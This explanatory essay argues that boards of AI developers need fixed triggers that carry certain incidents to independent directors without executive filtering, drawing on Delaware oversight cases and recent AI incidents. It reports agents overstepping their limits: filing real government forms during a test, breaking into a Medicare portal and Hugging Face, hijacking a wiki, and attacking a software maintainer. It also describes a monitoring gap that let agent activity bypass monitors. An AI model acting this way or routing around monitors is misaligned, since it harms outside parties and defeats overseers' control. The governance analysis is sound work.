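# Escalating AI Incidents to the Board Without Management Discretion

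## What is an escalation path that bypasses management?

An escalation path is the fixed sequence by which a warning passes from the person or system that notices a problem to those with authority to act. In most companies, the warning moves up through the ranks. An engineer tells a team lead, the team lead tells a vice-president, and an executive near the top decides whether, when and in what form to tell the board of directors. That executive's freedom to decide is called management discretion. A path that bypasses management removes it for a short list of events that the company writes down in advance. When one of these events happens, a report goes to a director the company has already named, and no executive can hold it back or rewrite it.

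Companies that build or deploy AI have a particular reason to want such a path, because many now run AI agents, which browse websites, run code and fill in forms with little supervision. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During a test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there over several months. The department processed none of them. One executive could fairly call this a glitch, while another could call it a near miss, meaning an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. If management decides what to report, whether the board learns of such an incident depends on which executive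 is in charge.

### Who runs a company and who oversees it

Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs a company day to day. The board, or governing body, oversees management. Under the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023), a non-binding standard that many countries use as a benchmark, the board guides strategy, oversees risk, chooses the chief executive and replaces them when necessary. Some of the board's directors may be executives. An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company or its executives, so the OECD recommends assigning independent directors to matters where managers' interests may conflict with the company's.

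Boards hand detailed work to committees, usually one for audit and sometimes one for risk. These committees monitor and advise, while the full board stays responsible for decisions. On paper, many companies already include AI in this structure. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. Of these, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a dedicated board committee for AI.

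The board is responsible for the company's risks, but the executives have the information about them, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Directors from outside the company work part-time, and Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that they rely on what executives give them, which may be what the executives think the board wants to hear. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* adds that directors often depend on management for information about management's own performance. To address this, the OECD recommends giving outside directors access to people such as the company secretary, the head of risk and the internal auditor (whose unit checks the company's controls and reports to the board), and letting them take independent advice at the company's expense.

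Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017), in *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, observe that most boards work well even though directors know less than executives, and argue that this gap is part of what makes outside directors effective. They have a point, because a board that read every bug report would be doing management's job, and doing it less well. But their argument supports keeping the list of automatic reports short rather than having none. Directors can do without most of what executives know and still need to hear about the few events that might change their minds on whether a product should be on sale.

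### A company about to release an agent

Tarnbrook, an invented company, sells accounting software to small firms. It plans to release an AI agent named Clerk in March 2027. Clerk will log in to a customer's accounts, fill in licence and tax forms, and submit them on government websites without a person checking each one. Tarnbrook's board has seven directors: the chief executive, the finance chief and five independent directors, three of whom form a risk committee that meets four times a year. The chief executive has promised investors the March date. Everyone who tests Clerk works for the head of engineering, who reports to the chief executive.

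Suppose that three weeks before release, the practice website goes down overnight. Clerk finds the real site of a city licensing office and submits eleven half-finished applications. By the time a tester sees them in the logs the next morning, the office has rejected all eleven. The tester tells her manager, who tells the head of engineering, who fixes the network setting that let Clerk reach the real site and mentions the incident to the chief executive on Friday. The risk committee next meets in seven weeks, a month after customers start using Clerk. Nobody has lied or behaved badly, but the directors still don't know about the incident.

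### The six parts of a path

A path that carries the same event to the directors needs a signal, a trigger, a recipient, a deadline, a required response and a record. An executive can delay, soften or stop the warning at any of these points, so each needs its own rule.

The signal is the alert, log entry or complaint that shows something has happened. Executives influence it long before any incident because they decide what the company monitors and who reads the results. Monitoring can also have unintended gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found while testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from the company's coding tool, so changing a single setting routed an agent's activity around them entirely. At Tarnbrook, the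 board would approve the list of what the testers log, management could not shorten it alone, and the failure of a monitor would count as a signal.

The next element is the trigger, a written condition that requires a report whenever the facts satisfy it. An executive can still avoid a report by classifying the eleven applications as "a test-environment issue". Any condition that depends on seriousness invites this, because somebody has to judge what is serious. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines control incidents to include "significant uninstructed actions" by AI agents that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. The word "significant" is reasonable in guidance but too open to judgment for a trigger. Charnock and colleagues note a related pressure on evaluators writing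 public summaries, who may leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even though it exposed an important weakness.

Public health has a stricter model. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) highlights the "always notify" conditions in the World Health Organization's health regulations, under which a country must report smallpox or a novel influenza regardless of how it expects the outbreak to develop. Tarnbrook's equivalent might read: *Clerk has submitted anything to an outside system that the test plan does not list.* A tester can answer that with a yes or a no. It is also a pre-harm trigger, meaning that it applies when a dangerous event occurs, before anyone has confirmed harm. Charnock and colleagues concede that good conditions are hard to write. Still, Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, wants boards to have clear, documented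 thresholds so that ambiguous AI failures are not missed.

An escalation path also needs someone to receive the report. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a "fast-track" for rapidly developing risks of severe harm. The company "can request" it, so using it is optional, and the urgent report still goes to management because it is sent to an internal safety group whose chair coordinates with the company's leadership. Charnock and colleagues see a weakness in relying on one senior employee, who may have reasons to play down a difficult finding or may lack the standing to get it acted on.

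An address with no named person responsible for it is no better. In September 2026 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, because one of its agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. That email was between two organisations, but a warning sent to a shared inbox within a company can go unnoticed in the same way. Naming a specific recipient and an alternate solves this. For Tarnbrook, the recipient could be the chair of the risk committee, with another independent director as the alternate.

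Direct board access means having the right and the practical means to reach directors without an executive's permission or editing. People soften reports as they pass them along. "Clerk filed eleven applications with a city office" becomes "a connectivity problem in testing, now fixed", which is accurate but useless. The chair therefore receives the tester's own words and the log extract unedited, and executives who want to add context write a separate note.

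The deadline needs a starting point as well as a number of hours, as the Medicare case shows. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports the Australian complaint that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, while *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts the wait at a month. Both figures are accurate, but they count from different dates. The agent broke in on 19 June, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August after a review of past runs, and OpenAI sent the disclosure email on 10 September. The email went out 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it.

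Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Waiting for the full facts is the most respectable reason to delay a warning, and probably the most common. Tarnbrook's rule would require a report within 24 hours of any employee first seeing the facts that meet the trigger. This first report can be four sentences long and contain errors, because a fuller one follows.

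A report can reach the board on time and still get no response if it is buried in an appendix to the board papers. IBM found that among organisations where an AI incident had reached the top, only 40% cited a change in AI governance policy or framework as a result. Many incidents call for no new policy, so the figure does not prove neglect, but it suggests that escalation does not guarantee action. The path therefore has to require a response. At Tarnbrook, the chair acknowledges the report within a day, and the risk committee meets within five days and decides in writing whether the release goes ahead. The release waits until the committee has decided. This default matters more than the timetable because it gives the people who most want to ship a reason to make sure the meeting happens.

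The path also needs a record, because without one an executive can later reclassify the event or claim to have mentioned it informally to a director. Tarnbrook's company secretary would keep a time-stamped log that nobody can alter, with an entry for each report, each acknowledgement and each time a tester considered the trigger and concluded that it did not apply. Information Age could trace the Medicare delays almost hour by hour only because an Australian minister, at a senator's request, tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Directors who want an equally detailed account of an incident at their own company have to arrange for the record beforehand.

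### Telling management, the board and the outside world

Discussions of AI incidents often treat the board and top executives as one audience. In IBM's survey, 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their "board or C-suite" (the top executives) in the past year. A yes could mean that directors met in emergency session or that the technology chief got a text message, and the survey doesn't separate the two.

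Reports to outsiders form a third category, and much of the public argument concerns them. NIST, NSA and CISA list three practices under the heading "Report": coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. A company could do all three and still leave its directors to learn the news from the press. Employees can also know about an incident that their company has not disclosed. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until Reuters broke the story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

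The threshold for telling the board about an incident should be lower than the legal threshold for telling a regulator. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but Fischer and Presta find that no case of an agent breaking out has clearly met the definition. In one of those cases, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A board using the same threshold would not have been told about it automatically.

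### Reports that nobody chooses to make

An automatic report also differs from whistleblowing, which depends on an employee's willingness to speak. Schuett writes that insiders keep quiet because they are torn between loyalty and conscience and because they fear retaliation. In his example, an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Under a trigger, the Tarnbrook tester doesn't have to accuse or judge her bosses. She sends the report because her job requires it, and she would be in breach if she didn't. That presumably makes the report easier to send, though a manager could still find ways to punish her.

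Companies need both triggers and employee reports. A trigger catches only events that somebody anticipated, whereas an employee can report anything, including a suspicion that the head of engineering has been deleting logs. The OECD recommends that an audit or ethics committee offer staff a confidential contact point for reporting illegal or unethical behaviour. Charnock and colleagues keep whistleblower protection alongside their formal escalation procedure for outside evaluators, in case that procedure fails.

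An automatic report, by contrast, doesn't need to be secret. The tester's message goes to the chair of the risk committee, the head of engineering and the chief executive at the same time. The chief executive then runs the response, because part-time directors have neither the skills nor the hours. Engineers cut Clerk's internet access and preserve the logs, and someone calls the licensing office. A chief executive who thinks the report is overblown can write to the chair within the hour to explain why.

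Charnock and colleagues prefer that evaluators report findings to a senior safety employee first, then to the board if a concern is particularly serious or remains unresolved. They want the developer to have an opportunity to respond internally. A simultaneous report preserves that opportunity, but the head of engineering can no longer close the network setting and mark the matter resolved without involving the directors.

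## What happens when executives decide what the board hears?

The Tarnbrook directors missed a test failure that hurt nobody, but real boards have missed far worse. At the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the car maker General Motors (GM) and the aircraft maker Boeing, people inside the company had signs of a deadly fault, the directors heard too late, and customers or passengers died. Shareholders sued all three boards in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. The judges traced where the warnings stopped and settled how much a board must do to keep itself informed, which is probably less than a newcomer would guess.

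### Good news went up at Blue Bell

The fullest account of Blue Bell is in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, was deciding only whether a shareholder's lawsuit could go ahead, so he read the allegations in the shareholder's favour. Many of them rested on board minutes, but none had been tested at trial.

In July 2009, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration saw condensation dripping into cartons at the Texas plant and told the chief executive, Paul Kruse. They returned in May 2010, found another drip and reported ten violations to him. Over the next few years, the state health department repeatedly ordered cleaning and repairs at the Alabama plant. The company's own tests were positive for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

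An outside laboratory reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant on 20 January 2014 and again on 24 January. The board met on 29 January, but the minutes don't mention either report. In April more listeria tests came back positive, and three tests found coliform bacteria, a sign of poor hygiene, far above the legal limit. That month the vice-president of operations, Greg Bridges, told the directors about "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator. In September he told them that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

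On 13 February 2015, Texas health officials told Blue Bell that they too had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. The company began a limited recall on 23 February. The directors first discussed the problem two days later and left the response to management. In late March they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his staff, and on 20 April the company recalled everything it made. Eight people had fallen ill, and three died.

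The warning stopped with Kruse and Bridges, who ran the plants. They didn't have to lie to the board, because the regulator's report and the audit may well have been good, and no rule required the two men to mention the rest. Strine listed what was missing: a committee for food safety, a regular place for it at board meetings, and a protocol requiring management to pass on safety reports. Even a protocol would have had to specify the right recipient, because Kruse became chairman of the board in 2014, and a report addressed to the chair would have gone to him.

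### At General Motors the warning stopped lower down

GM's top executives apparently did not know about their company's faulty ignition switches either. In some models, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, a knock to the key could turn the ignition from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine, power steering and power brakes then cut out, and the airbags did not inflate in a crash. Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook; Court Nixes Investors' Lawsuit Over Ignition Switch* (2015) reports that more than 100 deaths were blamed on the faulty ignition systems.

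GM recalled the first cars in February 2014. The next month it asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected 41 million documents. The timeline below draws on his Senate testimony in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014). It also draws on the facts in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015), where a Delaware judge took them from the shareholders' complaint and GM's board papers.

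| When | What people knew | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Engineers knew the cars stalled, but not that the airbags would then fail | Committees debating whether a fix was worth its cost |
| 2006 | The engineer who had approved the weak switch strengthened it and kept the old part number | With him; crash investigators did not learn of the change until 2013 |
| 2007 | GM staff saw airbags failing; outsiders linked the failures to the switch | GM's own files |
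| 2010–11 | Outside lawyers warned of punitive damages over airbags that had not inflated | In-house lawyers and low-level investigators |
| 2012 | A second law firm connected the switch with the airbags | In-house lawyers |
| May 2013 | Outside lawyers expected a jury to find the switch unreasonably dangerous | In-house lawyers, who settled the case |
| Late 2013 | A senior committee that decided on recalls heard of the problem | The committee, which lacked data on the cars affected |
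| February 2014 | GM recalled the first cars | The board heard |

In 2007, a crash investigator named Young worked out that a Cobalt's ignition had slipped before a crash and disabled the airbags. He had found a 2006 GM bulletin to dealers describing the switch problem. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), an electronic copy of his report was in GM's files that same year, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

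The lawyers' warnings failed to reach the board for a more mechanical reason, GM's limits on who could approve settlements. One committee of GM's legal department could approve up to $1.5 million and another up to $5 million. Anything larger needed the signature of the general counsel, Michael Millikin. In the 2013 case the lawyers settled for exactly $5 million, so neither Millikin nor the board learned what the outside firm had written. The written threshold worked as designed, but it was based on what a case would cost GM, which is a poor guide to how many other drivers have the same switch.

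Papers for a March 2012 meeting of the GM board's finance and risk committee listed quality incidents that killed or injured customers among "Key Events that Trigger Risk Exposure". Yet Valukas found that the board's system did not require anyone to report serious defects to the board, whether GM's lawyers, its engineers or outside agencies had found them.

Employees also had reason to keep quiet. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* highlights Valukas's finding that staff who wanted a change that affected other vehicles became responsible for the cost in those vehicles too. It was also hard to tell who was responsible for decisions. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes him as saying that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" while the identity of any decision-maker stayed "impenetrable". He found no deliberate cover-up.

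Not everyone accepts that account. In a press release, *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014), General Motors said that Millikin and the chief executive, Mary Barra, learned of the problem after the decision to recall. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that he had left out material showing that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. It added that GM's own reports of deaths and injuries had revealed the problem as early as 2004. The shareholders pointed out that Valukas's law firm had worked for GM before. If the critics are right, GM looks more like Blue Bell, where people near the top knew of the problem. In both versions, the directors found out in February 2014.

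### Boeing's board had no regular route for safety complaints

Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, let the main part of a shareholder suit against the directors proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. Boeing had internal processes for employees' safety complaints, but they did not extend to the board. Directors heard about safety when executives chose to bring it up, much as at Blue Bell.

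Zurn also treated the first crash as a red flag, a sign of serious risk that should have prompted the directors to act. That criticism concerned how they responded to a public warning. According to JD Supra, the court also noted allegations that the board had a misplaced focus on rapid production, and the board later agreed to settle for $237.5 million. Because of the settlement, no trial established what the directors had been told or by whom.

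### How the duty of oversight grew

Directors of Delaware companies owe their company a duty of care, which is roughly a duty to be attentive, and a duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith. Many companies, including GM, have exempted their directors from paying damages for carelessness alone, so a shareholder who wants money from a director personally usually has to show a breach of the duty of loyalty.

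The shareholder also sues on the company's behalf, since the loss is the company's. The board normally decides whether the company should sue, so the shareholder must first raise a reasonable doubt that a majority of directors could decide impartially. At Blue Bell, the lower court threw out the claim against the executives because the shareholder had cast doubt on directors holding only seven of the fifteen votes and needed eight. The Supreme Court found reason to doubt an eighth, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the Kruse family.

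The duty of oversight dates from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company. William Allen, the judge, wrote that a board must judge in good faith whether the company's reporting system is designed well enough to bring directors appropriate information in good time "as a matter of ordinary operations". That is still a fair description of what an escalation path is for. Allen left the system's level of detail to the board's business judgment and said that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make directors liable.

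Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and tied it to the duty of loyalty. A bank had paid $50 million after employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. The court held that directors can be liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, which in practice usually means ignoring red flags. In either case, the directors must have known they were failing in their duty. The bank's directors won because they had approved a compliance programme and received periodic reports on it.

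For years the first branch looked almost impossible to use because nearly every company has some kind of reporting. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside audits and regular briefings on operations, and the lower court dismissed the oversight claim largely for that reason. Strine reversed. He reasoned that the manuals and inspections showed only what management was doing, while the duty concerns what reaches the board. The directors' remaining defence was that management, "in its discretion", discussed general operations with them. Strine wrote that if this were enough, *Caremark* would be "a chimera", because executives touch on some operational matter at every board meeting of every company.

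He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes little besides ice cream. A board has to try in good faith to set up board-level monitoring of the risks central to the business, and general reporting about other things does not count. Zurn applied this stricter reading to aircraft safety. Directors can still design the monitoring system as they like.

The most recent step came in January 2023, when the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight too. The suit accused the former head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, a March 2026 post, law professor Pierluigi Matera writes that officers must therefore make sure information relevant to oversight is passed upward and must not suppress credible warnings. He adds that lawyers still debate whether the duty extends to officers. If the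 ruling holds, an executive who tells the board about the good audit and leaves out the bad tests could personally be in breach, whatever the directors did.

### Why a poor system can be enough

GM's shareholders sued its directors for not knowing about the ignition switch defect and lost. Vice Chancellor Glasscock dismissed the case in June 2015, before *Marchand*, and his reasoning shows how low the standard for board oversight is.

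The shareholders failed on the first branch because their own papers showed that GM had a system. Its board had a finance and risk committee from 2010 and moved the committee's work to the audit committee in 2012. Directors reviewed a list of the company's 25 top risks, which included product problems big enough to cause a large recall, and attended presentations on quality and safety. The shareholders even mocked them in the complaint for reading letters from individual customers. The shareholders' real grievance was that "it should have been a better system". Glasscock allowed that the legal department's settlement limits might show an overly bureaucratic arrangement of "information silos", but he thought this fell short of bad faith.

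The second branch failed because nobody had told the directors anything, so they could not have consciously ignored red flags. Glasscock saw a "critical difference" between a board that lacks information and one that disregards signs that its information systems are failing. Five Delaware Supreme Court justices, including Strine, took one day to uphold the dismissal for Glasscock's reasons in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2016).

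Neither GM's directors nor Blue Bell's knew about the faults that killed people in each case. The cases differ legally because GM's board had a committee and a stack of papers on risk. Other boards have escaped liability on similar grounds. Strine's footnotes include a case in which management deliberately hid the backdating of stock options from the audit committee, and the judge dismissed the claim against the directors. They also include Citigroup, which lost billions on subprime mortgages. Its directors won dismissal because the shareholders did not dispute that the bank had procedures for monitoring risk. Allen described an oversight claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and judges still repeat his description.

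The law therefore gives directors a reason to avoid automatic reports. Each report gives a director knowledge that a court can later hold against her, and with fewer reports she has fewer red flags to ignore. A cautious lawyer might advise Tarnbrook's risk committee to adopt a respectable charter with no triggers for automatic reports. This would help protect the directors from liability, but it would be bad for Tarnbrook's customers. It would also carry some legal risk, because a board that declines to hear about the main danger of its main product starts to resemble Blue Bell's.

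### Whether AI companies owe this duty

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI's for-profit company are all Delaware corporations. Anthropic and the OpenAI company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, but they still owe the duty of oversight. That duty applies whether or not a company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* warns private companies about *Marchand* because Blue Bell was privately held, with about $850 million in annual revenue.

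Other developers are not incorporated in Delaware. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Judges in those states can follow Delaware's reasoning but don't have to. Chinese and European developers are subject to their own countries' company law.

It is less certain whether a Delaware court would call AI safety mission critical. The comparison with Blue Bell, an ice cream company, is easier to make for a company that sells little except access to its models than for Alphabet, which has a large advertising business. The cases also rely on regulation. Strine wrote of a company's "central compliance risks", and Matera notes that the courts have pressed hardest in highly regulated industries. Blue Bell had federal and state food inspectors in its plants, whereas much of what an AI agent might do wrong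 breaks no rule written for AI, so a director could argue that there was little to comply with. A plaintiff could reply that an agent that breaks into someone's computer has broken ordinary law, and that customers' trust is as essential to an AI developer as it was to Blue Bell.

Even where the duty applies, ordinarily only shareholders can sue to enforce it, for losses to the company. An employee who saw the warning has no claim under it, and neither does a city office that received eleven unwanted applications.

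### Software that filters first

Executives are no longer the only filter. Matera notes that public companies now use AI to monitor compliance, detect anomalies and sort internal complaints, and argues that these tools shape what gets reported as well as speeding up reporting. Suppose Tarnbrook uses a model to sort customer messages, and nine customers write that Clerk submitted a form they had not approved. The model puts all nine messages under "account and login problems", a category that barely grows that week. The weekly summary shows only categories that grew by more than a tenth, so it leaves the complaints out. Nobody has hidden them, but somebody in management chose the categories and somebody set the threshold. Management now exercises its discretion through these settings, where it is harder to see and affects every complaint.

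GM had already faced a cruder version of this problem. It kept a database of safety data for the federal regulator, sorted by 24 vehicle systems. The shareholders alleged that ignition switch defects were not among the categories, so even with accurate reports, no one could directly track a trend in those defects.

In Matera's view, the legal standard stays the same but the evidence of good faith changes. If a model misses misconduct, the missing alert cannot by itself show that directors acted in bad faith, so a bad filter could protect a board just as GM's silos did. Working within existing doctrine, he proposes that directors treat signs of a failing filter as red flags in their own right, such as unexpectedly flat alert rates or a gap between the tool's results and what whistleblowers or regulators find. He also wants a named manager in charge of the system, regular reports on its performance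 and a credible channel for escalating its failures. Delaware lets directors rely on experts and vendors, but he warns that a board that never revisits that reliance may lose its protection.

This is a prediction from legal principle, and Matera gives no case in which such a tool kept a warning from a board, but the mechanism is plausible enough to plan for. At Tarnbrook, the simplest precaution would be to run the trigger on the original messages, before the sorting model processes them, and to give the risk committee a random sample of the complaints the model classed as minor.

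### The case for letting executives filter

Someone has to filter what reaches the board. Allen wrote in *Caremark* that requiring directors to have detailed information about every part of a business would be inconsistent with running a large one efficiently. GM alone issued 45 recalls within several months in 2014. Executives know which alarms come from a faulty sensor and which point to a problem that has happened twice before. They can act in an hour, while a board may need days to meet. They also spare directors false alarms, and directors who got a useless warning every week would stop reading them.

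The court cases are also a skewed sample. Shareholders do not sue over warnings that executives handled well, so the Blue Bell, Boeing and GM cases show how filtering can fail but not how often it does.

The number of positive tests did not justify filtering them at Blue Bell. Fifteen positives in two years is about one every seven weeks, and the directors could have read a one-line note on each in a few minutes a year. Bridges might have said that food plants often find listeria and that most positives come to nothing. That context would have been useful alongside the results, but the directors got reassurance without them.

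GM better supports the case for filtering, at least where the concern is the volume of information. Its directors had customers' letters, warranty costs and satisfaction surveys, but none of it helped them spot the faulty ignition switch. More raw material would probably have made the problem even harder to notice. The directors needed a rule that separated deaths and serious injuries from everything else.

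Context did harm at GM when engineers who examined the stalling cars in 2004 and 2005 drew on years of experience and concluded that a stall was not a safety issue, so they asked whether a fix was worth the money. Expert judgment is valuable when it is right, but a board that receives only the conclusion cannot tell whether it is.

The claim about speed is also weak. Blue Bell issued its first recall thirteen months after the January 2014 lab results. GM took ten months to recall the Cobalt after a plaintiff's expert dismantled the switches and showed GM staff that someone had changed them. Executives can act faster than directors, but sending a report to both at once, as at Tarnbrook, does not delay the executives.

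One objection to automatic escalation is that it would produce too many false alarms, and the cases don't show whether it would. If GM had sent its directors every letter in which an outside lawyer warned of punitive damages, the warning would have reached them about three years before the recall. But GM defends a great many lawsuits, and the opinion doesn't say how many such letters its lawyers received about other parts, so the rule might have produced three reports a year or three hundred. Glasscock made a related point when he described the demand for measures beyond settlement size as one made "in hindsight". A company can only learn how many reports a proposed trigger would produce by testing it on its own past records.

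So executives have a good case for filtering routine business but a weak one for filtering a short list of grave events. At GM, however, if Valukas is right, a rule binding only Barra and Millikin would have changed nothing before 2014, because neither had the information. The obligation to report has to fall on the engineer or lawyer who first sees the facts.

Even that would not have worked in 2004 if the rule had been to report any safety defect, because the engineers sincerely believed there wasn't one. They could have followed a rule to report any car that loses power while moving without judging whether it was safe or knowing how the airbags worked.

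## Which AI events should reach the board automatically?

An AI company's board needs triggers that are as easy to recognise as a stalling car, but it has to cover more kinds of failure than a carmaker's board does. An AI system can injure someone, break out of a test without hurting anyone, or cause small harms so often that they add up to a serious one. No single trigger covers all three, and the laws on reporting AI incidents to governments leave large gaps.

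### Six kinds of trigger

A confirmed-harm trigger applies once somebody has died, been injured or lost money because of the system. If Clerk files a false tax return and a Tarnbrook customer pays a penalty for it, the report goes to the chair of the risk committee. Few executives would object to this trigger. But the report always comes too late for the first victim, and it depends on the company learning of harm that may happen outside its own systems.

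Tarnbrook's rule about submissions to any system outside the test plan is a pre-harm trigger. For a large AI developer, an obvious example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, because a thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify escalating before harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Stolen weights can meet all three, the last because the developer sees the theft but the victims see only the attack, perhaps months later.

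A cluster trigger treats small incidents that share a cause as a single incident. The nine complaints that Tarnbrook's sorting model put under "account and login problems" would meet it. So would the sexualised images that users of the Grok image generator made without the consent of the people shown, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. An assessor might rate one such image as moderately serious, but the combined harm was severe.

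Ongoing harm needs a tolerance trigger, which means the board sets a limit in advance and requires a report when the rate of harm passes it. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That number is never zero, and a board can't hold an emergency meeting about it every week. But if a product's users double while the rate stays the same, the number of people in trouble also doubles without passing the limit, so a careful board would limit that number too.

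A near-miss trigger would cover the incident at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but an attacker could have found the same opening. Near misses are hard to define because someone has to judge what might have happened. Tarnbrook could avoid that judgment by asking who stopped the event. If Clerk sends a customer's tax payment to the wrong account and only the bank's check blocks it, the tester reports it because an outsider prevented the harm.

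A company can also break its own safety policy without any incident. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had alleged that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex crossed the "high risk" line for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required. A policy-breach trigger could require a report to the board whenever a model crosses a line in the framework and ships without a safeguard listed for that line. The report could go ahead without settling whether the company had broken its policy, and executives could attach their own reading of the wording. Directors have a financial reason to want that report. Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty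 of up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

### Diseases that countries must always report

Tarnbrook's pre-harm trigger borrows from the World Health Organization's "always notify" list, which includes SARS, smallpox and novel influenza. Gomez and colleagues explain that the duty to notify applies regardless of the number of cases and whether the outbreak is natural or a deliberate release. Once a laboratory confirms the disease, a health ministry can't justify a delay by arguing that there is only one patient or that it is tourist season.

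The list works because its diseases are rare and identifiable. Smallpox no longer circulates anywhere, so a confirmed case is never routine, and a laboratory test can show whether a patient has it. AI has fewer such events. Gomez and colleagues propose three: a model helps someone make progress towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody copies a model's weights out of the company, or the developer loses control of a model.

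Copying of model weights is the most objective trigger, since the weights either left the company's servers or didn't. Deciding whether a model helped someone with a weapon takes an expert's opinion. "Loss of control" is the hardest to define, because engineers can disagree about whether an agent that ignored one instruction was out of control. A board that wants it on the list would do better to name an event that a tester can find in a log, such as an agent that kept running after a stop command.

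### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether escalation criteria work on real incidents, which nobody had tested for AI. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI regulation, incident databases and other fields, and reduced them to eight. An assessor takes these in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
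3. Is it one of the three events that always require escalation?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and does the harm reach level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

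The answers lead to one of three labels. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The team applied the questions to ten incidents, asking what evidence was available at different times. They also varied details, such as the number of countries involved, to see when the label changed.

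Five incidents were classified as "escalate": a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, the Grok images, psychological harm to chatbot users, a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, and a network of websites that seeded chatbots' training data with propaganda. Two were classified as "alert": the Moltbook database, and a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

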